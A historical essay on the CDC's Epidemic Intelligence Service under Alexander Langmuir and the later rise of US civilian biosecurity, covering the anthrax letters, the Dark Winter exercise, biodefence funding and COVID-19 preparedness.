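Langmuir knew more about biological weapons than most doctors. From 1947 he sat on a top-secret military committee that judged them a distinct threat and recommended a major expansion of American research, for attack as well as defence. In the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began, the surgeon general appointed him to a committee to write a civil defence manual. Some forty years later he described this work in a memorandum, *Early publications on BW theory*, and explained that he had written two articles to get his profession to discuss a subject it was boycotting.

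The first appeared in March 1951, and the CDC (1951) printed an abstract in its bulletin. Langmuir started with laboratory accidents. At Michigan State College, 45 people in one building had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after someone used a centrifuge in the basement. In other laboratories, visitors who stayed only a few minutes had become infected. Centrifuges and blenders throw fine droplets into the air, and particles smaller than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) can travel deep into the lungs, while the nose and airways trap larger ones. Animal experiments suggested that the infectious dose was hundreds or thousands of times lower in these small particles than in larger ones. Such small particles seldom occur naturally, but an atomiser can produce them.

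Langmuir reasoned that if an accident could contaminate one building, an enemy could contaminate any building on purpose, or release a cloud over a whole city from aircraft or ships. A saboteur could also poison food or water. His argument did not rely on a new super-germ or an unstoppable plague, both of which the government's manual had dismissed as unscientific.

He presented the second article, *Biological Warfare Defense* (Langmuir and Andrews, 1952), to the American Public Health Association in San Francisco in October 1951, when the service had been running for three months. The National Academies quote his central claim that defence against biological sabotage required epidemiologists "available for call at a moment's notice anywhere in the country".

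Langmuir's case for training more epidemiologists held even if an attack was unlikely, because the country already had too few to deal with ordinary disease. Even a slight chance of biological warfare strengthened the case, and the new epidemiologists would still be useful if no attack came.

### What the doctors' draft did

The Korean War also solved Langmuir's recruiting problem. In a single week in early September 1950, a series of doctors applied to the CDC and asked to work in epidemiology. Congress was about to approve a draft of doctors starting in July 1951, and service at the CDC would count towards their obligation. Langmuir wrote to medical schools and schools of public health to find more recruits. In July 1951, 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in Atlanta.

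For the next two decades, he had more applicants than he could take because of the draft. He chose the best on their academic records and interviews, then told them they would always be on call, would have little chance to practise clinical medicine for two years, and could not negotiate their posting in advance. Many decided they preferred the armed forces. He thought those who still wanted to come were adventurous and at least open to a career in epidemiology.

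The draft probably did more for recruitment than the fear of germ warfare. In 1949, doctors and officers were already arguing about biological weapons, but Langmuir could find only two recruits. The service did not always depend on the draft, however. The draft ended in 1973, yet 384 physicians joined between 1971 and 1980, almost as many as the 391 who had joined in the previous decade. Some of the 384 still had a military obligation, so these figures slightly overstate how well recruitment held up without the draft. But by then the service had a reputation and hundreds of graduates who recruited for it.

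### How officers learned the work

New officers began with a short, intensive course built around past epidemics. In 1951, the CDC had so few teachers that it borrowed them from Johns Hopkins. Later, pairs of officers with only a year's experience led much of the teaching, because Langmuir believed people learn more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one.

About half the officers then went to the CDC's headquarters and field stations. Most of the others went on loan to state health departments, and a few to universities. Wherever they were, the CDC could call them away to an epidemic at any time, and expected to do so more than once a year. Some state officials resented losing them, but Langmuir rarely made exceptions. He recalled that officials who phoned for help were astonished to find a young epidemiologist in their office the next morning, or even the same day.

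Kelsey (2006), in *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive*, writes that Langmuir also created the post of chief officer, modelled on a hospital's chief resident, to help supervise the other officers and match them to their postings. The whole scheme resembles a hospital residency, in which doctors learn by treating patients under supervision. Because the recruits learned on the job and most were already qualified physicians, they needed only a few weeks of teaching before their first epidemic.

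Every spring since 1952 the officers have met in Atlanta to present their investigations. In Langmuir's time each had ten minutes to speak, followed by ten minutes of often relentless criticism. The CDC usually paid for graduates to come back too, because it thought they would be more useful in a national emergency if they kept up with the subject and with each other.

### Polio, smallpox and Legionnaires' disease

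The service made its name by responding to a vaccine accident. On 12 April 1955 the United States released Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and Langmuir had already planned how to watch for failures. On 25 April the CDC learned that a baby in Chicago had developed polio nine days after an injection, and an officer arrived the next morning. The day after that, an officer in Napa, California, phoned in a second case, and by evening there were six. Langmuir persuaded the government to set up emergency national surveillance, which occupied all 43 officers then in the service. By 6 May they had identified vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, as the likely source.

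According to the CDC's *Timeline*, the officers traced 260 cases to Cutter's vaccine. Some doctors wanted to stop vaccination altogether. The officers showed that the fault lay with one company, which gave the government a reason to resume vaccination after safety checks. Each state saw only its own few cases, though the states would presumably have noticed the pattern eventually.

Officers set up a similar system for the influenza pandemic of 1957. More than 100 worked on the ten-year smallpox eradication programme, whose director, D. A. Henderson, was a former officer. In 1976 officers investigated an unexplained pneumonia that killed about 30 people after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Joseph McDade, a CDC laboratory scientist, identified the bacterium that caused it some months later. But officers also investigated clusters of leukaemia in the early 1960s in the hope of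 finding a virus, with little result, and dozens took part in the failed campaign to eradicate malaria.

By 1980 the service had recruited 1,091 officers, including 925 physicians, 80 veterinarians and 44 statisticians. Hamilton counted about 2,600 graduates by 2006, and Schultz and Schaffner (2015), in *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*, reported that the service had trained more than 3,500 officers by 2014. Its investigations have become more varied. According to Hamilton, all investigations in 1952–56 concerned infectious disease, compared with 80% in 2001–05, when the rest covered problems such as pollution, injuries and chronic illness. In 2001–05, 17% of investigations were international.

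Langmuir's 1980 history shows where the first 979 graduates went:

| Occupation around 1980 | Graduates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice or business | 296 | 30% |
| University faculty | 278 | 28% |
| Federal government | 206 | 21% |
| Other health organisations | 74 | 8% |
| State or local health departments | 61 | 6% |
| Residency or further study | 59 | 6% |
| Other | 5 | under 1% |

Of the 206 graduates in the federal government, 144 worked at the CDC, where many held top positions. Langmuir declined to calculate a success rate from these figures because he could not tell how many graduates had planned such careers before they joined. He did not count those in private practice as complete failures, since some were often the first to report a new epidemic.

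### Why ordinary outbreaks kept them in practice

This interim work was good training for the kind of attack Langmuir described. If a saboteur poisoned a reservoir or released a cloud of bacteria, local doctors would see a sudden group of patients with the same illness. Someone would have to confirm the diagnosis, work out where and when the patients were exposed, and stop others from being exposed. Officers did the same work when they traced hepatitis to contaminated shellfish in Mississippi and New Jersey in 1961. In both the 1950s and 2001–05, about 4–5% of investigations involved the germs that officials now rank as the most dangerous terrorist weapons, several of which, such as anthrax and plague, also infect people naturally.

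States also asked for help all year round, so the CDC could pay officers from its polio or influenza budget without waiting for a war. Unlike the physicists who lost their posts around 1970, officers had a new outbreak to work on within months.

Most officers left after their two-year term, but others replaced them. In the 1960s, when 461 people joined, about 90 were serving at any one time, all actively practising. Langmuir counted the 267 graduates in federal, state and local government as a disciplined cadre for a national disaster, and the other 712 as a reserve. He was sure that the vast majority would answer a call, but nobody ever tested this.

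Practice on natural outbreaks teaches people to expect natural causes. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. State and CDC investigators traced the illness to the salad bars but blamed infected food handlers. A criminal investigation uncovered the attack a year later.

Specialist knowledge of biological weapons fared worse. Langmuir's San Francisco talk made the front page there, but he thought it had no lasting effect. The civil defence programme declined, and most doctors and microbiologists went on ignoring the subject or shunning colleagues who took it seriously. He predicted in his memorandum that even a small terrorist attack would quickly end this complacency, as the anthrax letters did in 2001.

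### Did the military argument help public health?

According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, the CDC in the late 1940s was an obscure office far from Washington that needed money and powers from Congress and the states. Worries about biological warfare, together with the growing number of vaccines, helped it persuade them. By 1960 it was responsible for the federal response to epidemics and for the control of venereal disease and tuberculosis. Schultz and Schaffner count 48 training programmes modelled on the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which cover 60 countries and have produced more than 3,000 epidemiologists.

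In *Preemptive biopreparedness* (2001), published a few months before the anthrax letters, the historians Elizabeth Fee and Theodore Brown concluded that the United States had no real cause to fear a communist biological attack. In their view, preparing for one contributed to the Cold War climate, narrowed the scope of public health and brought no sustained benefit to health programmes across the country.

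They seem to be right about the threat. In 1951 American soldiers in Korea began arriving in hospital with unexplained fever and internal bleeding, and several thousand United Nations soldiers caught the disease. It was natural, though a mysterious disease among troops at war easily raises suspicions of a germ attack. *A Brief History of Bunyaviral Family Hantaviridae* reports that researchers found the first firm evidence of the disease's source in 1976, in the lungs of Korean field mice. The outbreak also came too late to explain Langmuir's plan, since he was recruiting by the autumn of 1950.

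The best-known accusations of germ warfare in Korea were made against the United States in early 1952, and a commission under Joseph Needham, a scholar of China, endorsed them. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that documents from Russian archives suggest Soviet, Chinese and North Korean officials fabricated the claims, although some historians still dispute this. Langmuir later dated the Chinese accusations to autumn 1950, perhaps because he had come to remember them as one of the reasons for his own work.

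None of this shows that Langmuir was unreasonable in 1950, when he knew that his own government was developing such weapons and could assume that Moscow was too. But Fee and Brown's charge that he fed the Cold War climate is fair. Like the atomic scientists, he warned of a weapon and helped his own side to develop it. His committee's report became a major basis for expanding the American programme, which included offensive weapons. He also appeared in a 1951 television programme, *What You Should Know About Biological Warfare*, and described how an enemy might attack the country, according to *Dr. Alexander Duncan Langmuir (born 1910)*, a collection of texts about him.

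The charge of narrowing is weaker against the service itself. At first it investigated only infectious disease, when heart disease and cancer were already killing far more Americans, but communicable disease was then the CDC's whole job. The service later helped to widen that job. In 1964 Langmuir assigned an officer to an obstetrics department in Atlanta, which began the CDC's work on family planning.

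Fee and Brown have better evidence on local health programmes. Only 61 of the first 979 graduates were working in state or local health departments around 1980. Officers on loan helped those departments, but they left after two years and could not replace permanent nurses or clinics. Langmuir himself complained in 1980 that state and city health departments relied on universities to train their staff, and said they should set up their own programmes.

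The two sides therefore partly measure different things. The fear of attack helped to build a lasting federal corps but did much less for everyday local services. Whether it took money from those services depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. If Hamilton is right that Langmuir's first request failed, Congress was not eager to pay for public health for its everyday benefits. The corps also began with only 23 people, so it can't have diverted much. The criticism fits the larger civil defence campaign better, because that campaign produced manuals and alarm but very little that lasted.

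### Cuts and reversals in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the service escaped the Trump administration's first round of CDC layoffs. On the night of Friday 10 October, during a government shutdown, the administration sent dismissal notices to more than 1,000 CDC employees. They included roughly 70 of the service's officers, according to the Oman Observer's *Trump administration lays off dozens of CDC officials*. Newsday identified the officers as members of the 2023 and 2024 classes. The administration withdrew their notices over the weekend, according to Axios' *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* (2025).

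Fortune (2025) reported that a federal health official, speaking anonymously, attributed the mistaken notices to a glitch. The health department's spokesman said that every recipient's own division had judged them non-essential. Debra Houry, a former senior CDC official, said that layoff notices went out by administrative code, so a single code could cover a whole unit.

About 600 other dismissals stood after the weekend, including those of experts on measles and overseas Ebola outbreaks, according to Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say*. A judge then temporarily blocked the layoffs. Such losses matter to the service even when its own officers keep their jobs, because the officers are on two-year training posts and need experienced epidemiologists to supervise them.

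The service celebrated its 75th year at its annual conference in April 2026. Its chief, Eric Pevzner, said he would like money to hire more officers but that "we're still doing everything that we've always done", as Huang (2026) reported in *A look at the latest developments at the CDC*. Officers had recently investigated severe streptococcal infections in Hawaii, diphtheria in Micronesia and drug overdoses in Arizona. Pevzner did not say how many officers he had. There were 161 in 2003, but the 70 or so notices of 2025 may not have reached everyone in the service, so the two numbers don't show how far it has shrunk.

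The CDC, which runs the Epidemic Intelligence Service, had about 27% fewer staff by June 2026 than in fiscal 2024, according to Federal News Network's *CDC's Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale* (2026). It was then responding to one of the largest Ebola outbreaks on record, and managers were asking employees to volunteer to screen airline passengers. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports a union's count of 95 new hires between January and July, about one for every six people laid off.

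In October the CDC's leaders said they had almost finished a plan to rebuild its staff. Employees had heard similar promises since March (Heckman, *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*, 2026). In November the United States lost its measles elimination status, and the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, acknowledged how hard the news would be for staff who had spent years on the disease (Heckman, *CDC looks to bolster employee morale after U.S. loses measles elimination status*, 2026). New officers will have plenty of measles outbreaks to investigate, but probably fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

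## Civilian biosecurity: ready before the anthrax letters, tested again by COVID-19

D. A. Henderson joined Langmuir's corps in the 1950s and later directed the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox. In the 1990s he followed the main federal meetings on preparing for bioterrorism and found them full of police officers, firefighters and arms control specialists. Nobody came from a hospital or a health department, he told Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine. Henderson and a few colleagues set out to bring doctors into the subject. The field, now usually called biosecurity, covers protection against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

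### Persuading doctors that it was their problem

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize at 33, had worried about germ weapons for decades. In his weekly *Washington Post* column, which ran from 1966 to 1971, he warned that such weapons were uncontrollable. The National Library of Medicine's *Science and the Public Interest* records that he also advised American negotiators on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons but has no inspection system. After 1985 he met Soviet scientists regularly to find out how big their country's secret weapons programme was.

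Most doctors ignored the subject. Henderson told Tuma, in an interview for Discover magazine, that even specialists thought bioterrorism improbable until 1995. That year the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and turned out to have been working on biological weapons too. Iraq also admitted that it had built a biological arsenal. Even then Henderson hesitated to speak publicly. He explained in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* (Henderson, 1998) that he had feared publicity might tempt somebody to attempt an attack, and changed his mind only because the likely attackers seemed to have thought of everything already.

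His case for involving doctors was practical. Emergency services know at once what has happened and where after a bomb or gas attack, but the first sign of a biological attack would probably be sick people arriving at several hospitals, days later, with a disease that few of the staff had ever seen. The country therefore needed alert doctors, better laboratories and more epidemiologists, all of which would also help against natural epidemics. Lederberg made the same point at a presidential event in January 1999, saying that biological defences "must be regarded as a branch of public health" (transcript in White House, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1999). Langmuir had argued much the same in 1951.

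Henderson was ahead of his profession, but the White House was already interested in the threat of biological weapons. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) shows President Clinton discussing it with Lederberg and other scientists on 10 April 1998. Clinton later joked that the panel had given him experts to cite, so nobody would think he had been reading too many novels late at night. That year Congress increased funding for chemical and biological preparedness by 39%, according to Clinton's remarks in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), and some of the money went to the first civilian stockpile of medicines.

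Many people thought the alarm was exaggerated. Clarke (1999), who was coordinating the effort for Clinton, acknowledged in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* that some critics believed the only big biological weapons programme had ended with the Soviet Union. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, complained the same year that analysts were piling worst case on worst case without facts. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, wrote in *Bioterrorism* (1999) that the likelihood of an attack was "entirely unknown" and that one might never occur.

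### The Hopkins centre and the Sloan Foundation

Henderson expected somebody else to take the lead and wanted to return to working on vaccines for poor countries. When nobody did, he founded the Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. He hired Tara O'Toole, a specialist in occupational medicine who had been responsible for safety in the American nuclear weapons complex. She thought the job would be temporary and part-time. Thomas Inglesby, an infectious disease doctor, became her deputy. They needed little extra training because they already knew medicine and only had to learn about weapons and government.

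Henderson thought the country should have at least three such centres. He spent a day at Harvard, including its Kennedy School, where Ford had funded an arms control centre. Harvard replied some weeks later that it had neither the expertise nor the leadership.

The Hopkins group first had to find an audience. In February 1999 it held a two-day symposium for 950 people from 46 states and ten other countries, most of them in medicine or public health (Henderson, *About the First National Symposium on Medical and Public Health Response*, 1999). A second followed in 2000. Between 1999 and 2002 the group also published a series of papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on how to treat victims of the weapons most likely to be used (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *2018 Annual Report*, 2018; the centre has changed its name several times).

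The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in New York gave the centre $3.5 million. The foundation's president, a former head of research at IBM, said that very few people were interested in terrorism at the time, let alone bioterrorism (*Ralph Gomory*, Government Executive, 2004). The grant was part of a biosecurity programme on which the foundation spent $44.1 million between 2000 and 2010. Paula Olsiewski, who ran the programme, studied the field, chose a small number of people and organisations, and invited them to apply.

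Sloan spent much of the money on work other than training experts. It helped develop Ready.gov, the federal website that tells households how to prepare for emergencies, paid for Interpol to train police forces, and worked with engineers on air filtration for large buildings. It also supported the Fink report, a National Academies study of research that could be used in attacks as well as in medicine. GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) adds that the programme contributed to federal guidance meant to stop companies that sell synthetic DNA from supplying unknown buyers with the material to make a dangerous virus.

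The programme ended because Sloan funds each subject for about ten years, apart from a few long-running commitments, and not because anybody judged it a failure. Other funders were leaving at the same time. The Carnegie Corporation had spent more than $11.5 million on biological weapons since 2000 and was winding its programme down by early 2009, and MacArthur had left by 2013. Olsiewski told GiveWell that public pressure fades when several years pass without an attack, so biodefence is often short of money.

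The standard history of Sloan's programme is *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (Gronvall, 2012). Gigi Kwik Gronvall worked at the centre that Sloan had funded, and she dedicated the book to Gomory and Olsiewski. Henderson wrote the foreword and Inglesby wrote the afterword. The book is probably a good record of what Sloan paid for, but it is not an independent source on whether the money mattered.

In the same decade, Carnegie's first grants in this field supported scholars who wanted to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, with a 2001 conference as their target. The Bush administration refused to support the new rules, partly because inspectors would have had to look closely at drug companies and American biodefence work. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* describes how the foundation then turned to teaching biologists about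 the misuse of their research. Unlike the Hopkins group, which needed only its own government to agree, Carnegie's grantees needed the consent of governments they could not persuade, as did the scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy in 1946.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington to play the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself, and working journalists questioned the players at a mock press conference. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had the idea, and O'Toole and Inglesby wrote the exercise with two analysts from the research institute ANSER. A terrorism institute in Oklahoma City funded it, rather than Sloan, according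 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*.

The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of 280 million, and they argued with Keating over who should get them. After 13 days of the scenario they had no vaccine left, 16,000 people had smallpox and 1,000 had died. The organisers told them that in the worst case 3 million people might catch the disease and 1 million might die. Several participants said afterwards that they had known almost nothing about epidemics. Nunn told Congress in July that the country's lack of preparation was a real emergency.

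The worst case depended heavily on the assumed rate of spread. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), the designers supposed that 3,000 people caught smallpox at the start and that each patient infected ten more. At that rate, the third round of spread would produce 3 million cases. If each patient infected three others instead, it would produce 81,000. The designers based the tenfold rate on past outbreaks in Europe and said they did not intend it as a prediction, but few people who heard about Dark Winter in the following months will have known that. The point about vaccine was sounder, since even the smaller epidemic would have set off a scramble for doses.

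Relatively few people heard about Dark Winter until the attacks of 11 September. Vice President Dick Cheney then watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. Pitt Med reports that the government ordered new vaccine within the week, and the centre's website calls the exercise highly influential in the decision to buy a national stockpile. However, the CDC had already signed a contract for 40 million doses before the exercise at Andrews. By March 2002 the manufacturer was under contract for 209 million. Dark Winter contributed to the increase, as did the attacks and the anthrax letters, which would have frightened any government into buying more.

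### What was ready when the letters came

In testimony dated 24 August 2001, Lederberg told a Senate committee that bioterrorism was a matter of "transcendent importance" (Lederberg (2002), in *Testimony of Joshua Lederberg, Ph.D*). A few weeks later, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill.

Some of the preparation worked. In 1999 the CDC had begun linking state laboratories into a network that could test for the most likely weapons, and a Florida laboratory in that network confirmed the first case within two days of a doctor suspecting it. Hospitals had treatment guidance that the Hopkins group had published two years earlier. The new stockpile supplied antibiotics for thousands of people who might have breathed in the spores. But health officials treated Senate staff within days and were much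 slower to protect the postal workers who had handled the same mail, two of whom died.

The group also had people ready to take government jobs. In November 2001 Henderson became director of a new federal office for public health emergencies, and after leaving that post in April 2003 he stayed in the health department as an adviser (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *D. A. Henderson, MD, MPH*). Gomory noticed that many people Sloan knew and supported were working in government. O'Toole later ran science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, and Margaret Hamburg, who had played the health secretary in Dark Winter, became head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

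Federal spending on defence against biological weapons nearly quadrupled in a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation added up the budgets, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Health department | Defense Department | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 324 | 734 | 269 | 1,327 |
| 2002 | 2,980 | 1,046 | 944 | 4,970 |
| 2003 | 4,035 | 1,053 | 516 | 5,604 |
| 2004 | 3,704 | 1,246 | 2,256 | 7,206 |

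The 2001 total includes $175 million for the Postal Service, presumably emergency money voted after 11 September, so ordinary spending before the attacks was nearer $1.15 billion. After 2002, annual spending stayed between $5 billion and $7 billion for most of the decade, excluding a separate fund for buying new drugs and vaccines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*.

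The Sloan Foundation says its programme drew so much attention to biological threats that government funding rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010. The figures above show about a fivefold rise by 2004, so Sloan must have measured from a much smaller base, probably civilian programmes alone. In any case, most of the increase came within months of the anthrax letters. At $6 billion a year, the government spent the equivalent of Sloan's ten-year budget roughly every three days.

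The allocation of money is better evidence that the early recruits mattered. The health department's share of spending rose from 24% in 2001 to 60% in 2002 and 72% in 2003. Without Henderson's group, Congress might have given more of the money to the police, rescue and military bodies that had dominated the meetings of the 1990s. But patients hospitalised with anthrax showed the need for doctors more vividly than any symposium could, and the department would have gained some funding whoever had been advising it.

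Public health departments gained less than they had hoped. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, state and local laboratory spending surged only briefly after 2001, though many laboratories used the money to buy equipment and hire staff. Funding for the federal programme that prepares hospitals for disasters fell fairly steadily from 2003 to 2018 (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020, *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*).

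The experts' influence also contributed to an expensive and embarrassing failure. In December 2002 President Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme. Rose's *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* attributes it partly to persistent advocacy by specialists. The government hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers first, but fewer than 40,000 volunteered. This was because the vaccine has real side effects and many health workers doubted there would be an attack, which never came.

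### Did biodefence make an attack more likely?

Henderson's old worry about publicity had some basis. In an April 1999 memo, found on a computer that reporters later obtained in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri remarked that his organisation had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Many American officials and experts, including Henderson's colleagues, had been issuing such warnings. Al-Qaeda's efforts came to very little, but the memo is very direct evidence that warning about a weapon can draw an enemy's attention to it.

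More seriously, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had posted the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010. The department suggested that he wanted to rescue the anthrax vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on, which had been in trouble until the letters arrived.

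No jury tested this account. The FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to review its laboratory work, and in February 2011 the academy's committee reported that the genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove it. The committee found that scientific evidence alone could not settle the question. It did not examine the rest of the case, which included Ivins's unexplained nights in the laboratory and some strange emails. The Justice Department answered that it had never relied on science alone. Several of Ivins's colleagues remained unconvinced. Ivins is the most likely culprit, though the evidence against him is weaker than the FBI's confidence suggested.

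If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attack that created demand for biodefence experts was carried out by one of them. The army had employed him since 1980, so the civilian field wasn't responsible for his access. But the boom that followed the attacks gave many more people similar access. Government auditors found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, though some of that growth may reflect better registration. The country had five laboratories at the highest level before the attacks and about 15 by 2007, including some not yet finished. By 2008 nearly 15,000 people at about 400 institutions had permission to handle the most dangerous agents. No reliable count of such people exists for 2001, because the earlier rules covered laboratories that shipped these agents, not everyone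 who kept them.

The risk of an attack from within grows with the number of people who have access. At an invented rate of one authorised person in 100,000 misusing that access each year, a workforce of 1,500 would face a 1.5% annual chance of such an attack, and a workforce of 15,000 would face about 14%. The government tried to lower the rate with background checks from 2002 and stricter rules after Ivins's death. Nobody knows how much these measures lowered it, and Ivins had held a security clearance.

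Accidents have been more common than crimes. In 2014 the CDC found that it might have exposed about 75 of its own staff to live anthrax, and in 2015 the army admitted that one of its laboratories had for years been sending nearly 200 others live anthrax samples labelled as dead. Nobody fell ill in either case. Supporters of the laboratories reply that the country couldn't have developed vaccines and tests without them. By the early 2010s the pharmaceutical side of the programme had added 11 new products to the emergency stockpile, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, which puts total investment in civilian biodefence since 2001 at about $79 billion.

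In 2005 more than 750 biologists made a different complaint in an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Since 2001, they said, NIH grants for research on pathogens likely to be used as weapons had risen about fifteenfold, while grants for research on common laboratory bacteria and more ordinary diseases had fallen. The NIH disputed their figures and said that biodefence money was new money, which Congress would not have approved for research on other bacteria. The NIH was probably right about Congress, but laboratories and young researchers can work on only one thing at a time, and they work on what they can get grants for.

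The civilian field tried to restrain some of this. The Fink report led the government to set up an advisory board on research that could be misused. According to its own history, the Hopkins centre helped drive the debate over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which ended in a federal funding pause in 2014. Yet prevention got less than 2% of federal money for biological weapons defence between 2001 and 2008, by the arms control centre's count.

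COVID-19 has sharpened the argument. The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected bat coronaviruses partly to give warning of the next pandemic, and American agencies paid for some of that work. If the virus escaped from the institute, research meant to prevent pandemics caused the worst one in a century. Some intelligence agencies think an escape is likely and others do not, and the evidence made public so far doesn't settle the question.

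### First in the rankings

In October 2019 the Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn had co-founded, published the Global Health Security Index. They worked with researchers from the Economist Intelligence Unit to score 195 countries out of 100 on their laws, plans and capacity for dealing with epidemics. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second.

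On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference to show how well prepared the country was. By mid-2022 more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, a higher death rate than in most other rich countries.

In 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, coped with the first months of the pandemic. Other early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths. The largest comparison, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and each other.

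The index's defenders reply that raw death counts make countries with older populations and more complete records look worse. COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. They also count their deaths more completely. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of those deaths and the other 20%, the first country's recorded death rate will be four and a half times as high.

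Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tested this in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. When they compared countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores did better on average. This answers the early studies fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the *Lancet* study, which had also adjusted for age and tried to correct for missing data. Several of Ledesma's co-authors had also worked on the index, and estimates of excess deaths in countries with poor records come largely from statistical models. The evidence suggests that preparedness, as the index measured it, probably helped somewhat on average but did not protect a country that used it badly.

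The compilers also pointed to a warning in their own data, which ranked the United States 175th for access to health care and gave it the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. They had nonetheless ranked the country first overall, in a format that made it easy for a president to show off the result.

### What the experts advised, and what leaders did

Politicians sometimes ignored experts who were right. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned Americans to expect severe disruption to daily life. The warning angered Trump, and the White House soon put the vice president in charge of what officials said. In April a team at the Hopkins centre proposed hiring 100,000 people to trace patients' contacts, for $3.6 billion. States hired some tracers, but the federal government never organised a national force. The federal government had used up most of the best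 masks in its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and by early 2020 neither Congress nor the Obama and Trump administrations had replaced them.

But the experts had not agreed among themselves. In 2006 Inglesby, Henderson, O'Toole and Jennifer Nuzzo published a paper sceptical of quarantines, long school closures and bans on public gatherings in an influenza pandemic, because of the social damage they do. Two doctors in President Bush's White House, Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, were then arguing for early closures, and the CDC broadly adopted their view in 2007. In February 2020 Nuzzo told Congress that travel restrictions were unlikely to keep the virus out. By that spring the Hopkins centre supported strict distancing. An official would have had trouble finding settled advice in the field, so the biosecurity experts were a loose community rather than an epistemic community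 in Haas's sense.

Expert bodies made some of the worst early mistakes. The CDC's first test kits didn't work, so for several weeks in February health officials could hardly track where the virus was spreading. Until April, the agency also advised healthy people not to wear masks.

Vaccines are the strongest evidence in the field's favour. The American agency BARDA, which pays companies to develop medicines that have no ordinary market, had given Moderna nearly $1 billion for its vaccine by July 2020. Congress created BARDA in 2006 through an act that the Hopkins centre says it helped to shape with its analysis and advocacy. Regulators released the vaccines under emergency use authorisation, a faster alternative to ordinary approval. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* traces the procedure's American origins to defence against bioterrorism after 2001. The first vaccine was authorised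 in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. BARDA and the emergency rules were both set up after the anthrax letters and were ready for COVID-19. Congress could have created something similar during the pandemic, but companies would have lost months while several thousand Americans were dying each day.

The preparations of the 2000s helped most with things a federal agency could buy, and much less where the response depended on local health departments, steady leadership or public trust.

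### Money and posts since 2015

Philanthropic money came back five years after Sloan left. In April 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving, granted $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group that lobbies for better federal policy. Open Philanthropy called it one of its first major grants in the field and later renewed it with $1.3 million. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, roughly six times what Sloan spent. They pay for cheap respirators, ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in shared rooms, sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen, and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which were already on Sloan's list.

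Sloan had worried about terrorists, whereas Coefficient Giving worries most about pandemics bad enough to threaten civilisation, including ones that new technology makes possible. It gave the Hopkins centre $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, and in the same period the centre published the field's first working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks". As at Stanford and Harvard after the Cold War, the field's focus shifted somewhat as its funding changed, and it is hard to say which drove the other.

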